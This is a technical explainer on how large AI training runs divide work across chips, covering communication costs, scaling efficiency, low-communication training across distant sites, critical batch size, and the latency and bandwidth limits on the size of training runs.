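Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, but a single training run can use only part of it. Each chip regularly needs results from other chips, and it sits idle while those results are sent or while a slower chip finishes. Dividing the work also gives each chip smaller matrices to multiply, which lowers arithmetic intensity.

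Developers have to accept these losses because large models don't fit on one chip. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 12,900 GB of memory, of which the parameters take up 810 GB. The rest holds the gradients (the effect of each parameter on the error), the optimizer's records and intermediate results from the forward pass. An H100 has 80 GB, so storing all this takes about 161 of them.

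### Four ways to divide the work

A developer can divide the batch, the matrices, the sequence of layers and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts.

*Data parallelism* divides the batch among several copies of the model. At the end of each step, the copies add up their gradients in an exchange called an *all-reduce*, so that they all make the same change to their parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter in every step. This amount doesn't depend on how much text the copy has processed, so a larger batch allows more arithmetic per byte of traffic. Chips can also do much of the exchange during the calculation, by sending one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's.

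Plain data parallelism stores the whole model on every chip. Sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each. Each chip must then fetch the missing parameters from the others before using them, which adds traffic and can make chips wait.

*Tensor parallelism* divides individual matrices among chips. Each chip multiplies the incoming numbers by its part of the matrix, and the chips then combine their partial results. The next layer needs the combined result, so the chips usually have to wait for it. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

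*Pipeline parallelism* splits a model's layers into successive groups, called stages, and assigns each stage to a different chip. The chips send data only between adjacent stages, but a stage can't start until the previous one has produced output.

The hypothetical run from the first section shows how much the traffic differs. Suppose its 400-billion-parameter model has 120 layers and a width of 16,384. The developer spreads each copy over 64 chips, in eight pipeline stages of eight chips each, and uses tensor parallelism within each stage. The 10,000 chips then hold 156 copies, each of which processes about 100,000 tokens per step. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to this arrangement, with 16-bit numbers. It compares the roughly 450 GB/s that an H100 can receive over NVLink from the other GPUs in its server with the 50 GB/s it can receive over the network from other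 servers.

| Method | What each chip receives | GB per chip per step | Time at 450 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | gradients, once per step | 25 | 0.06 s | 0.5 s |
| Tensor parallelism | partial results, in every layer | 176 | 0.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | results at the stage boundaries | 0.8 | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |

At peak speed, the arithmetic for one step would take 3.8 seconds. Tensor parallelism over the slow network would nearly double that time, and the actual traffic is up to twice as high as in this estimate because attention may need its own exchanges. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server and use the network for data and pipeline parallelism.

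### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch went through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be working at a time and the chips would be idle 88% of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into *microbatches* that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches:

idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

In the forward pass, the last stage waits while the first microbatch passes through the p − 1 stages before it, then processes m microbatches. The backward pass is the same in reverse. With eight stages, the idle fraction is 47% for 8 microbatches, 18% for 32 and 10% for 64.

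In the hypothetical run, 100,000 tokens per copy amount to about twelve texts of 8,192 tokens. If each text is one microbatch, the chips are idle 7/19, or 37%, of the time. Doubling the number of chips without enlarging the batch would leave six texts per copy and raise the idle fraction to 54%. Cutting the texts into smaller microbatches would reduce the idle time, but each chip would have to read its parameters from memory more often, because it must read them again for every microbatch.

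Better schedules avoid much of this loss. *Interleaving* gives each stage several separate blocks of layers, so every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With i blocks per stage, i × m replaces m in the formula. In the example, giving each stage five blocks of three layers would reduce the idle fraction from 37% to 10%. Pipeline traffic would grow fivefold to about 4 GB per chip, which is still small.

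Another schedule separates the two calculations of the backward pass. Each stage first computes the gradients of its inputs, which the previous stage is waiting for, and computes the gradients of its own parameters when it would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a version that removes the idle time completely, but it needs about twice the memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages, or 15 for eight stages. These idle-time calculations assume that all stages take equally long, which developers can only approximate.

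### Sending tokens to experts

*Expert parallelism* places different experts on different chips. In each expert layer, the chips send each token to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so its forward pass requires 116 exchanges and its backward pass another 116. If each exchange moves 200 MB at 50 GB/s, it takes 4 milliseconds, and all 232 take almost a second.

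These exchanges are hard to overlap with computation because each token uses only a few small experts, which leaves little arithmetic to do while the data moves. When the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it finishes late, and the other chips also have to wait for it. *Piper* (2026) measured such exchanges among 2 to 64 GPUs and found that bandwidth dropped sharply once the exchanges spanned more than one server.

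Large runs combine several methods. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s with attention matrices split two ways, layers split into eight stages, and experts spread over 64 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, for a dense model on a very large cluster, total traffic is lowest when the developer scales up all the methods together. A cluster 16 times as large would ideally use four times as much tensor parallelism, twice as much data parallelism and twice as much pipeline parallelism. The calculation treats all links as equally fast, so it understates the benefit of keeping tensor parallelism inside a server.

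### Weak and strong scaling

*Weak scaling* increases the work in proportion to the number of chips, usually by enlarging the batch. *Strong scaling* keeps the work fixed and uses more chips to finish it sooner. The same measure applies to both:

scaling efficiency = speed-up ÷ factor by which the number of chips grew

Amdahl's law describes strong scaling. If a share s of the running time on one chip goes to work that the chips can't divide, n chips give:

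speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose a step takes 100 seconds on one chip, and 5 of those seconds go to work that can't be divided among chips. With 64 chips, the other 95 seconds shrink to 1.5 and the step takes 6.5 seconds. The speed-up is 15.4 and the scaling efficiency is 24%. Even an unlimited number of chips couldn't make the step more than 20 times as fast.

Gustafson's law describes weak scaling. Here s is the share of time that the indivisible work takes on the whole cluster:

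speed-up = s + (1 − s) × n

If each of the 64 chips gets its own 95 seconds of divisible work, the step still takes 100 seconds. One chip would need 5 + 64 × 95 = 6,085 seconds to do the same work, so the speed-up is 60.9 and the scaling efficiency is 95%.

The second result looks much better because the job has grown. In training, a bigger job means a larger batch, and increasing the batch beyond the *critical batch size* saves little time. Both laws also assume that the indivisible part stays the same as chips are added, but communication often takes longer with more chips.

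### Measurements on up to 2,048 GPUs

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of scaling in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained Llama models in BF16, mostly a small one with 7 billion parameters, on servers with eight H100s each.

The weak-scaling test used only sharded data parallelism and gave each GPU two texts of 4,096 tokens per step, so the batch grew from 1 million tokens on 128 GPUs to 17 million on 2,048. Up to 128 GPUs, the GPUs could do most of the communication during the arithmetic. Beyond that, collecting the parameters took longer with every server added, while the arithmetic per GPU stayed the same. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, whereas Gustafson's law with a fixed overhead would have predicted almost no loss. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts,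 so each token took about 50% more energy.

However, most of this loss was avoidable. At 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 52.6%, while power rose by only about 30 watts per GPU. If four GPUs share each matrix, the exchanges of sharded data parallelism involve groups of 512 GPUs instead of 2,048. With this change, throughput per GPU was about 96% of what it had been on 128 GPUs without tensor parallelism. But communication increased substantially when tensor parallelism extended beyond the eight GPUs of a server.

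The strong-scaling test kept the batch at 32 texts while the cluster grew from 16 to 256 GPUs. Even with the best division of work at each size, MFU fell from 40% to less than 15%, so using 16 times as many GPUs made training less than six times as fast. The test was unusually hard because a batch of 131,000 tokens spread across 256 GPUs leaves only 512 tokens per GPU. In a larger test with 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, going from 512 to 2,048 GPUs lowered MFU by more than 30%.

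The table converts these results into scaling efficiencies.

| Test | Number of GPUs | Speed-up | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing batch, sharded data parallelism | 128 to 2,048 | 10 | 63% |
| Growing batch, with tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs | 128 to 2,048 | 15.3 | 96% |
| Fixed batch of 32 texts | 16 to 256 | below 6 | below 38% |
| Fixed batch, larger test | 512 to 2,048 | below 2.8 | below 70% |

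Fernandez and colleagues also compared two generations of GPUs, using the best division of work for each. MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100. Multiplied by the rated peaks, these percentages give 186 and 404 useful TFLOP/s, so the H100 was 2.2 times as fast in practice, although its rated peak was 3.2 times as high. Arithmetic speed more than tripled between the two generations, but NVLink bandwidth grew by only 50% and network bandwidth doubled. Because the arithmetic finished sooner, there was less time for communication to run alongside it. A forecaster who applied the A100's MFU to the H100's peak would have overestimated the H100's useful speed by 46%.

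These results date from 2024 and depend on the software and the model. Meta achieved an MFU of about 40% when training Llama 3.1 405B, which shows that careful engineering can preserve utilisation on much larger clusters than the one Fernandez and colleagues used.

### Larger groups and better overlap

Since 2024, NVIDIA has enlarged the group of GPUs that share fast NVLink connections from 8 to 72, the number in a GB200 or GB300 rack. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the bandwidth of a GB200 as 1,800 GB/s in both directions combined, twice that of an H100. With 192 GB per GPU, a GB200 rack has about 13,800 GB of memory, just enough to hold everything that NVIDIA counts toward the memory needed to train Llama 3.1 405B.

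The larger group helps expert parallelism most. When NVIDIA spread experts over 64 H100s instead of 8, the time to send tokens to them by the standard method rose from 1.3 to 9.2 milliseconds. On GB200s, where all 64 GPUs fit in one rack, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.93 milliseconds. Before further optimisation, these exchanges took up about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time inside a GB200 rack and 40–60% on H100s in separate servers.

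NVIDIA's measurements of whole training runs are less clear. In FP8, DeepSeek-V3 reached 1,048 useful TFLOP/s per chip on GB200s and 368 on H100s. That is a gain of 2.8 times, compared with the 2.5 times expected from the ratings, but NVIDIA used 1,024 H100s and only 256 GB200s. Qwen3-235B, which ran in BF16 on 256 GPUs of each type, reached 750 TFLOP/s on GB200s and 320 on H100s, a gain of 2.3 times and slightly less than expected. In both cases, useful speed kept up with peak speed better than it did between the A100 and the H100, when it lagged well behind. NVIDIA also forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which removes one source of waiting.

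High throughput is also possible without a large fast-linked group. Tao and colleagues reached their 858 TFLOP/s on 512 GPUs in groups of eight. Some of NVIDIA's results are higher, but Tao and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the models, batches and software also differ. Large runs still depend on the slower network because they span many racks. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) tested its software on 512 GPUs in GB300 racks, which requires at least eight racks, and 8,192 GPUs would need more than a hundred.

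Google connects many more chips in one group than NVIDIA does. A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips, and the Ironwood system has 9,216. However, each TPU has direct links only to a few neighbours, so data for a distant chip must pass through others. In an NVIDIA rack, switches connect every GPU to every other. Group size alone is therefore not enough to compare the two designs.

Software has also become better at overlapping communication with computation. NVIDIA's method combines the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so the chips do arithmetic for one while exchanging tokens for the other. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, this reduced the share of time chips spent waiting for expert exchanges from 30–40% to less than 5%.

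The whole run speeds up by less than one would expect from these percentages, because the exchanges use some of the GPU's processors and make matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. Suppose a step takes 100 units of time, 35 for exchanges and 65 for calculation, and half of the calculation is matrix multiplication. Hiding nearly all of the exchange time would shorten the step to about 68 units if matrix multiplication did not slow down, but with the slowdown the step would take about 77.

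By June 2026, NVIDIA had reported almost complete overlap for DeepSeek-V3 once the pipeline was full. Better scheduling made the benchmark 8% faster, and balancing the pipeline stages added another 4%. Such gains get smaller as less waiting time remains.

### Training across distant sites

All the methods so far exchange data in every step. This becomes impractical over long distances. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 GB in a 16-bit format, and sending it once over a connection of 5 gigabits per second takes 38 seconds.

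DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces traffic by letting several groups of chips train separately for many steps. Each group has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. After H steps, the groups compare their parameters with those they started from:

combined change = average over all groups of (old parameters − new parameters)

DiLoCo treats this difference as a gradient and applies it with momentum, so part of each earlier change carries over into the next. All groups then continue from the result. Momentum gives a much better model than simply averaging the parameters. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but the groups still send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) instead divides the model into fragments, which the groups synchronise one at a time while they keep training.

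Even then, a slow or broken group holds up all the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group sends its fragments to a central program and continues without waiting. The program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. In their experiments, the groups exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step and had two steps to complete each exchange. For a model with 12 billion parameters, sending one fragment takes 1.6 seconds at 5 gigabits per second.

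The next table compares Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups, with data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. The model has 5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Useful time is the share of the cluster's time spent on completed training steps. The scores are averages over several tests.

| Simulated cluster | Method | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
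|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | Data parallelism | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| No failures | Decoupled DiLoCo | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| 150,000 chips | Data parallelism | 88% | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| 150,000 chips | Decoupled DiLoCo | 98% | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| 1.2 million chips | Data parallelism | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 1.2 million chips | Decoupled DiLoCo | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences in score are small and go in both directions. Results were also similar for dense models with up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. But the cluster sizes are simulated, and the experiments used roughly a thousand chips. In the simulation, each chip fails once a year, about six times the rate in Meta's Llama run, so the 150,000 simulated chips fail about as often as 900,000 of Meta's would.

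Training groups of chips separately can also make the model worse. When Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of TPUs, groups finished their steps at different times, and the central program often combined the work of only one group. The average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. It recovered to 37.0 when the program waited briefly for results from other groups, which didn't require the chips to stop.

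Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would be that such training works over ordinary links between data centres.

Other successors to DiLoCo have reduced communication further in smaller experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compresses the information that the groups exchange and reports up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo and up to 3,000 times less than ordinary data parallelism.

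*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem that updates can be out of date by the time they arrive. In its method, the groups alternate between two versions of the parameters, training one while they exchange changes to the other. Models trained this way had a lower loss than those trained with earlier methods that carry out the whole exchange during computation, but *LACCO* tested only models with up to 0.5 billion parameters and up to 16 copies.

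Low-communication training could allow developers to combine sites that each have too little power for a large run. But the published evidence comes from much smaller runs. Those compared in the table took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP each, a thousandth of the hypothetical run. Each site would still need fast links between its chips, because a copy of a frontier model is spread across many chips that must exchange data at every step.

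### Interconnect figures in a forecast

To forecast useful training speed, we need to know the bandwidth between chips and how many chips share fast links, as well as peak FLOP/s. The table compares three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The last column divides peak 16-bit FLOP/s by NVLink bandwidth to give the number of operations a chip could do in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink.

| GPU | GPUs in the fast-linked group | NVLink bandwidth per GPU, GB/s | FLOP per byte of bandwidth |
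|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 600 | 520 |
| H100 | 8 | 900 | 1,100 |
| GB200 | 72 | 1,800 | 1,390 |

From the A100 to the H100, the arithmetic needed to hide each byte of communication doubled, while the group of chips joined by fast links stayed the same size. From the H100 to the GB200, it rose by about a quarter, while the group became nine times as large. A trend in bandwidth per chip would not show this growth in group size, which matters most for mixture-of-experts models. The network between servers is a separate limit, and peak arithmetic per byte of its bandwidth rose from about 12,500 FLOP for the A100 to 19,800 for the H100.

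Measured scaling efficiency can replace some of these calculations if the forecaster knows the test behind it:

useful FLOP/s of the larger cluster = useful FLOP/s of the smaller cluster × growth in the number of chips × scaling efficiency

A scaling efficiency of 63% is hard to interpret without knowing the two cluster sizes, the model, the batch and how the developer divided the work. An inefficient small cluster makes a large one look good by comparison. If MFU falls from 20% to 19% as a cluster grows, scaling efficiency is 95%. If it falls from 50% to 40%, scaling efficiency is 80%, but the larger cluster does more than twice as much useful work per chip as the larger cluster in the first example.

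MFU measured on the full cluster already includes these losses. The 40% in the hypothetical run applies to all 10,000 chips, so multiplying it by a scaling efficiency would count the same waiting time twice. Forecasts need a scaling efficiency only when they start from a smaller cluster or extend today's MFU to a larger cluster than anyone has tested.

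## How far parallel training can go: batch size and latency

More chips shorten training only if they can work at the same time. A developer can divide one layer among a thousand chips, but the layers and the training steps have to run in order. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. The chips also need the updated parameters from one step before they can calculate the gradients for the next.

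The hypothetical run from the first section has 120 layers and takes 810,000 steps. If each layer needs two matrix multiplications in sequence in each direction, a step is a chain of 480 multiplications and the whole run is a chain of about 390 million. At 9 microseconds each, close to the minimum on current hardware, the chain would take about an hour. That is far less than the run's 90 days, but the chain gets longer as models gain layers and train on more tokens. Larger batches shorten it because the same number of tokens takes fewer steps.

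### How noise limits the batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of this estimate by B. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses this to derive how large a batch can usefully be.

The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter. Suppose the loss has slope g and curvature h, and the slopes calculated from single examples vary around g with variance σ². The training software moves the parameter by a step size ε times the estimated slope. On average, the loss then falls by:

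ε × g² − ½ × ε² × h × (g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is:

(g² ÷ 2h) ÷ (1 + (σ²/g²) ÷ B)

A noiseless gradient would give g² ÷ 2h, the maximum. The ratio σ²/g² is the *noise scale*:

improvement per step = maximum ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The simplest version of the noise scale is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, divided by the gradient's squared length. A more exact version weights both quantities by the curvature of the loss.

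The table applies the formula to three batch sizes. It gives steps and tokens as multiples of the minimum of each needed to reach the same loss, assuming that the noise scale stays constant.

| Batch size | Improvement per step, share of maximum | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the noise scale | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the noise scale | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |

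Going from the first row to the second makes the batch ten times as large and cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5. The next tenfold increase cuts it by a factor of only 1.8 and requires 5.5 times as many tokens. The *critical batch size* marks the change between the two:

critical batch size = fewest possible tokens ÷ fewest possible steps

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of training examples. In theory, this batch size equals an appropriate average of the gradient noise scale over the run.

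The derivation assumes an ideal step size, a loss that is nearly quadratic around the current parameters, and a simple optimizer that follows the gradient directly. McCandlish and colleagues tested the result on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, across values from about 20 images to more than 10 million game observations. The Dota figure is a lower bound, because a full set of training runs would have cost too much. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during training, because the gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise stays about the same.

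### Measurements on language models

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. The derivation does not cover Adam, so measuring the critical batch size directly is safer.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the point where training takes 20% more tokens than it would with a small batch. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on 1.7 to 25 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew with the amount of data to the power of 0.47:

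critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × (training tokens in millions)^0.47

The resulting critical batch size is in sequences of 512 tokens. The paper's forecasts only work out if data is measured in millions of tokens, although a caption gives the unit as billions. For 100 billion training tokens, the critical batch size is about 2.5 million tokens. When Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied model size, the exponent was only 0.087. Ten times as much data therefore allows a batch three times as large, while ten times as many parameters allow one only 1.2 times as large.

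Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size barely increases with model size when models are trained on the same data. This conflicts with the view that the critical batch size depends on loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so its gradients should be noisier relative to their size and it should benefit from larger batches. McCandlish and colleagues saw this pattern in the noise scale of an older type of language model.

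In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that the useful batch size depends on the amount of training data, not on model size. They trained hundreds of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, using 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to estimate how many tokens were needed to reach a given loss. Earlier researchers had fitted batch size to loss or to training compute, but Bergsma and colleagues found that those relations hold only when the model size or the number of tokens per parameter is fixed.

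Their results also depart from the theory's prediction that very small batches make the best use of data. Trained on the same amount of data, a model with 610 million parameters reached a loss of 2.579 with batches of 63 sequences, 2.563 with 252 and 2.891 with 8,064.

The definition of critical batch size affects these results considerably. Bergsma and colleagues, like McCandlish and colleagues, define it as the batch size at which the number of tokens needed doubles. For the largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained, their fitted curve gives a critical batch size of 1.3 million tokens under the 20% rule and 5.7 million under the doubling rule.

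In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the limit changes during training. They took copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. From each copy they started several branches with different batch sizes, trained each branch on 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size at two points as the limit rose. The new run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

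The noise scale of the two OLMo models was several orders of magnitude below the measured limit, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Tao and colleagues use the noise scale only to give an intuition for why large batches stop helping, and that limited use seems right for language models.

It is unclear whether the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of training data. Merrill and colleagues describe the two earlier studies as finding growth with roughly the square root of the data. But if the critical batch size levels off within a run, its average over the run must also level off as runs get longer. For the hypothetical run of 13 trillion tokens, Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of about 25 million tokens, so the run's batches of 16 million are within the limit under both results. The results differ for larger runs, but neither is strong evidence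 there, because the formula is based on runs of at most 25 billion tokens and the OLMo runs had a budget of 600 billion.

### The latency limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run can become before sequential work limits it. Their model is a stack of L blocks, each of which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. It trains on 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The calculation ignores attention's comparisons between tokens. It also assumes that chips never fail and that experts receive equal numbers of tokens, so the results are optimistic.

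The relevant hardware measure is *latency*, the minimum time an operation takes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed smaller and smaller matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that none took less than about 4.5 microseconds. At the A100's peak speed, that is enough time to multiply square matrices with sides of about 890, so cutting the matrices up further saves no time. On an H100 with the same minimum, the sides would be about 1,300, because a faster chip reaches the minimum at larger matrix sizes. Communication between chips also takes microseconds, and they put the total latency, t_L, at 9 microseconds. Multiplications in current training runs take 1 to 10 milliseconds, so latency hardly matters yet.

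To stay busy, a pipeline with one block per stage needs about 2L microbatches. Each chip performs six multiplications per microbatch, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

time per step ≥ 2L × 6 × t_L = 12 × L × t_L

A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, which takes 20N ÷ b steps with a batch of b tokens. If all the steps must fit into the training time t_train:

N ≤ (b × t_train) ÷ (240 × L × t_L)

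Training takes three multiply-accumulates (MAC) per parameter per token, or 60N² in total for a dense model. If each layer has E experts and every token uses one of them, the total is 60N² ÷ E. Substituting the largest possible N gives the latency limit on training compute T:

T ≤ (1 ÷ 960E) × (b × t_train ÷ (L × t_L))² MAC

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 blocks. Three months are about 7.9 million seconds, so for a dense model:

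(4 × 10^6 × 7.9 × 10^6 ÷ (100 × 9 × 10^-6))² ÷ 960 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 MAC ≈ 3 × 10^30 FLOP

Beyond this size, chips spend more and more time idle. A developer who accepts this can send each batch through the layers as quickly as possible, which takes 4L multiplications per step instead of 12L. The model can then have three times as many parameters, or 440 trillion, and use nine times as much compute, about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It would train for 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. This limit is absolute for the given batch size, depth, latency and training time, because adding chips cannot shorten the steps.

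### Why bandwidth matters first

The latency limit assumes that a chip's work can be split into pieces small enough to finish in 9 microseconds. In practice, pieces that small would need more data per operation than the network and memory can supply.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one large processor. It stores a square block of a parameter matrix and multiplies it by the numbers for a small group of tokens. If the block's side doubles, the arithmetic quadruples but the network traffic only doubles. The network can keep up if the side is at least 26,400. For each group of tokens, the server must also read the accumulated gradients from memory and write them back, and memory can keep up if the group has at least 591 tokens. At 3.96 × 10^15 MAC per second, the smallest efficient piece of work takes:

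26,400² × 591 ÷ (3.96 × 10^15) ≈ 104 microseconds

This is about 12 times the latency. Because the largest efficient run depends on the square of this time, the bandwidth limit is more than 100 times lower than the latency limit, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

A fuller simulation, which searched for the best way to divide the work, gave the same figure for dense models on H100s. The limit here is the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The A100's limit was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, because its network is faster relative to its arithmetic.

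Beyond the bandwidth limit, utilisation falls gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips therefore run at about half the utilisation and do about four times as much work. When latency is the limit, adding chips does not increase the amount of work done.

For H100s, either a faster network or lower latency alone would help only moderately. In the simulation, cutting all latencies to a tenth raised the limit for dense models to 1 × 10^29 FLOP, and connecting every GPU at NVLink speed raised it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in latency is close to the best possible with anything like present technology.

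Newer hardware has raised the bandwidth limit. Applying the same formula to a rack of 72 GB200s gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, if each GPU has the same 50 GB/s connection to other racks as an H100 has to other servers. Faster arithmetic lowers the limit, but the larger group of GPUs with fast links raises it by more.

### What the batch size does to the limit

Like the latency limit, the bandwidth limit depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the critical batch size to grow with training compute to the power of 1/6, about as fast as depth, so they kept this ratio constant in their formulas. If data grows with the square root of compute, Zhang's exponent of 0.47 for data is equivalent to an exponent of 0.235 for compute. DeepSeek fitted an exponent of 0.33, but for the *optimal* batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of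 data.

The table shows how much these differences matter on H100s. The second and third rows use the bandwidth-limit formula with 20 tokens per parameter and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of how depth grows with model size. The last row comes from their simulation.

| Assumption about the batch | Batch size at the limit | Bandwidth limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 million tokens, 100 blocks | 4 million | 2 × 10^28 |
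| Plateau found by Merrill and colleagues | 17 million | 3 × 10^28 |
| Growth found by Zhang and colleagues | 350 million | 4 × 10^30 |
| DeepSeek's fit | 26 billion | 3 × 10^33 |

The limit varies by five orders of magnitude on the same hardware. The last row is the least credible because it extrapolates a fit from small runs to batches of billions of tokens, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call it rather optimistic. The second and third rows both rest on direct measurements but differ by a factor of more than 100.

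Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warned that training a smaller model on more data takes more steps and leaves less work to divide within each layer. However, such a model has fewer layers, and it can also use larger batches if its critical batch size grows with data. With four times as many tokens per parameter and the same compute, the chain of sequential operations would be about two thirds longer with a fixed batch, but only a fifth longer if the batch grows according to Zhang's formula. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that small models trained on a lot of data can best balance training time and compute.

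### How close the largest runs are

The size of the largest training run can only be inferred. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph described 10^28 FLOP as two orders of magnitude above the largest run to date, which implies that run used about 10^26 FLOP. If training compute has since grown at Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year, the largest run in late 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

A rough check against hardware suggests that an actual run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP is plausible but by no means certain. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If this single site worked on nothing else for 90 days, at 40% of its 16-bit peak, it could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

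The next table uses 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP as the starting point and assumes continued growth by a factor of 5 a year.

| Limit for a dense three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of the 2026 estimate | Years until reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Bandwidth, GB200 racks | 2 × 10^29 | 80 | 2.7 |
| Latency, efficient training | 3 × 10^30 | 1,200 | 4.4 |
| Latency, absolute | 2 × 10^31 | 8,000 | 5.6 |

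If the starting point were off by a factor of 3, these dates would shift by about eight months. The uncertainty about batch size is much larger. With batches of 16 million tokens instead of 4 million, all four limits would be 16 times higher and would be reached 1.7 years later.

Training runs may become unaffordable before they reach either latency limit. At the 2024 H100 rental price of about $3.50 per hour, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. Cheaper chips would make larger runs affordable but would not change the latency limits in the table.

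### Generating long answers

Reinforcement learning adds another sequential process, because a model writes its answers one token at a time. In the earlier example with Llama 3 70B, eight H100s generate 40 answers at once, each 32,000 tokens long. As the cache fills, the time per token rises from about 5 to 21 milliseconds, so a full set of answers takes about seven minutes. If every update has to wait for answers from the latest version of the model, at most about 18,600 updates fit in 90 days, compared with 810,000 steps in the hypothetical pre-training run.

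Spreading the model over more chips would speed up generation until latency became the limit. The model has 80 layers, so each token passes through about 160 multiplications in sequence. If each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, an answer of 32,000 tokens would still take 46 seconds, so 90 days would allow about 170,000 updates.

Larger batches may compensate for some of this. McCandlish and colleagues expected more gradient noise, and therefore larger useful batches, when rewards are rare or come only after many actions. Long reasoning problems often have both features. Developers can also start new answers before the latest update is finished, but these answers come from a slightly outdated model. Longer answers add sequential steps in either case, so answer length affects training time even when the total number of tokens stays the same.

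### Which measures predict the limit

Raising peak FLOP/s lowers the bandwidth limit if bandwidth stays the same, because faster chips need larger pieces of work to be fully used. Peak FLOP/s does not appear in the formula for the latency limit. The table shows how each limit changes when one quantity doubles or halves and the others stay fixed, following Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas.

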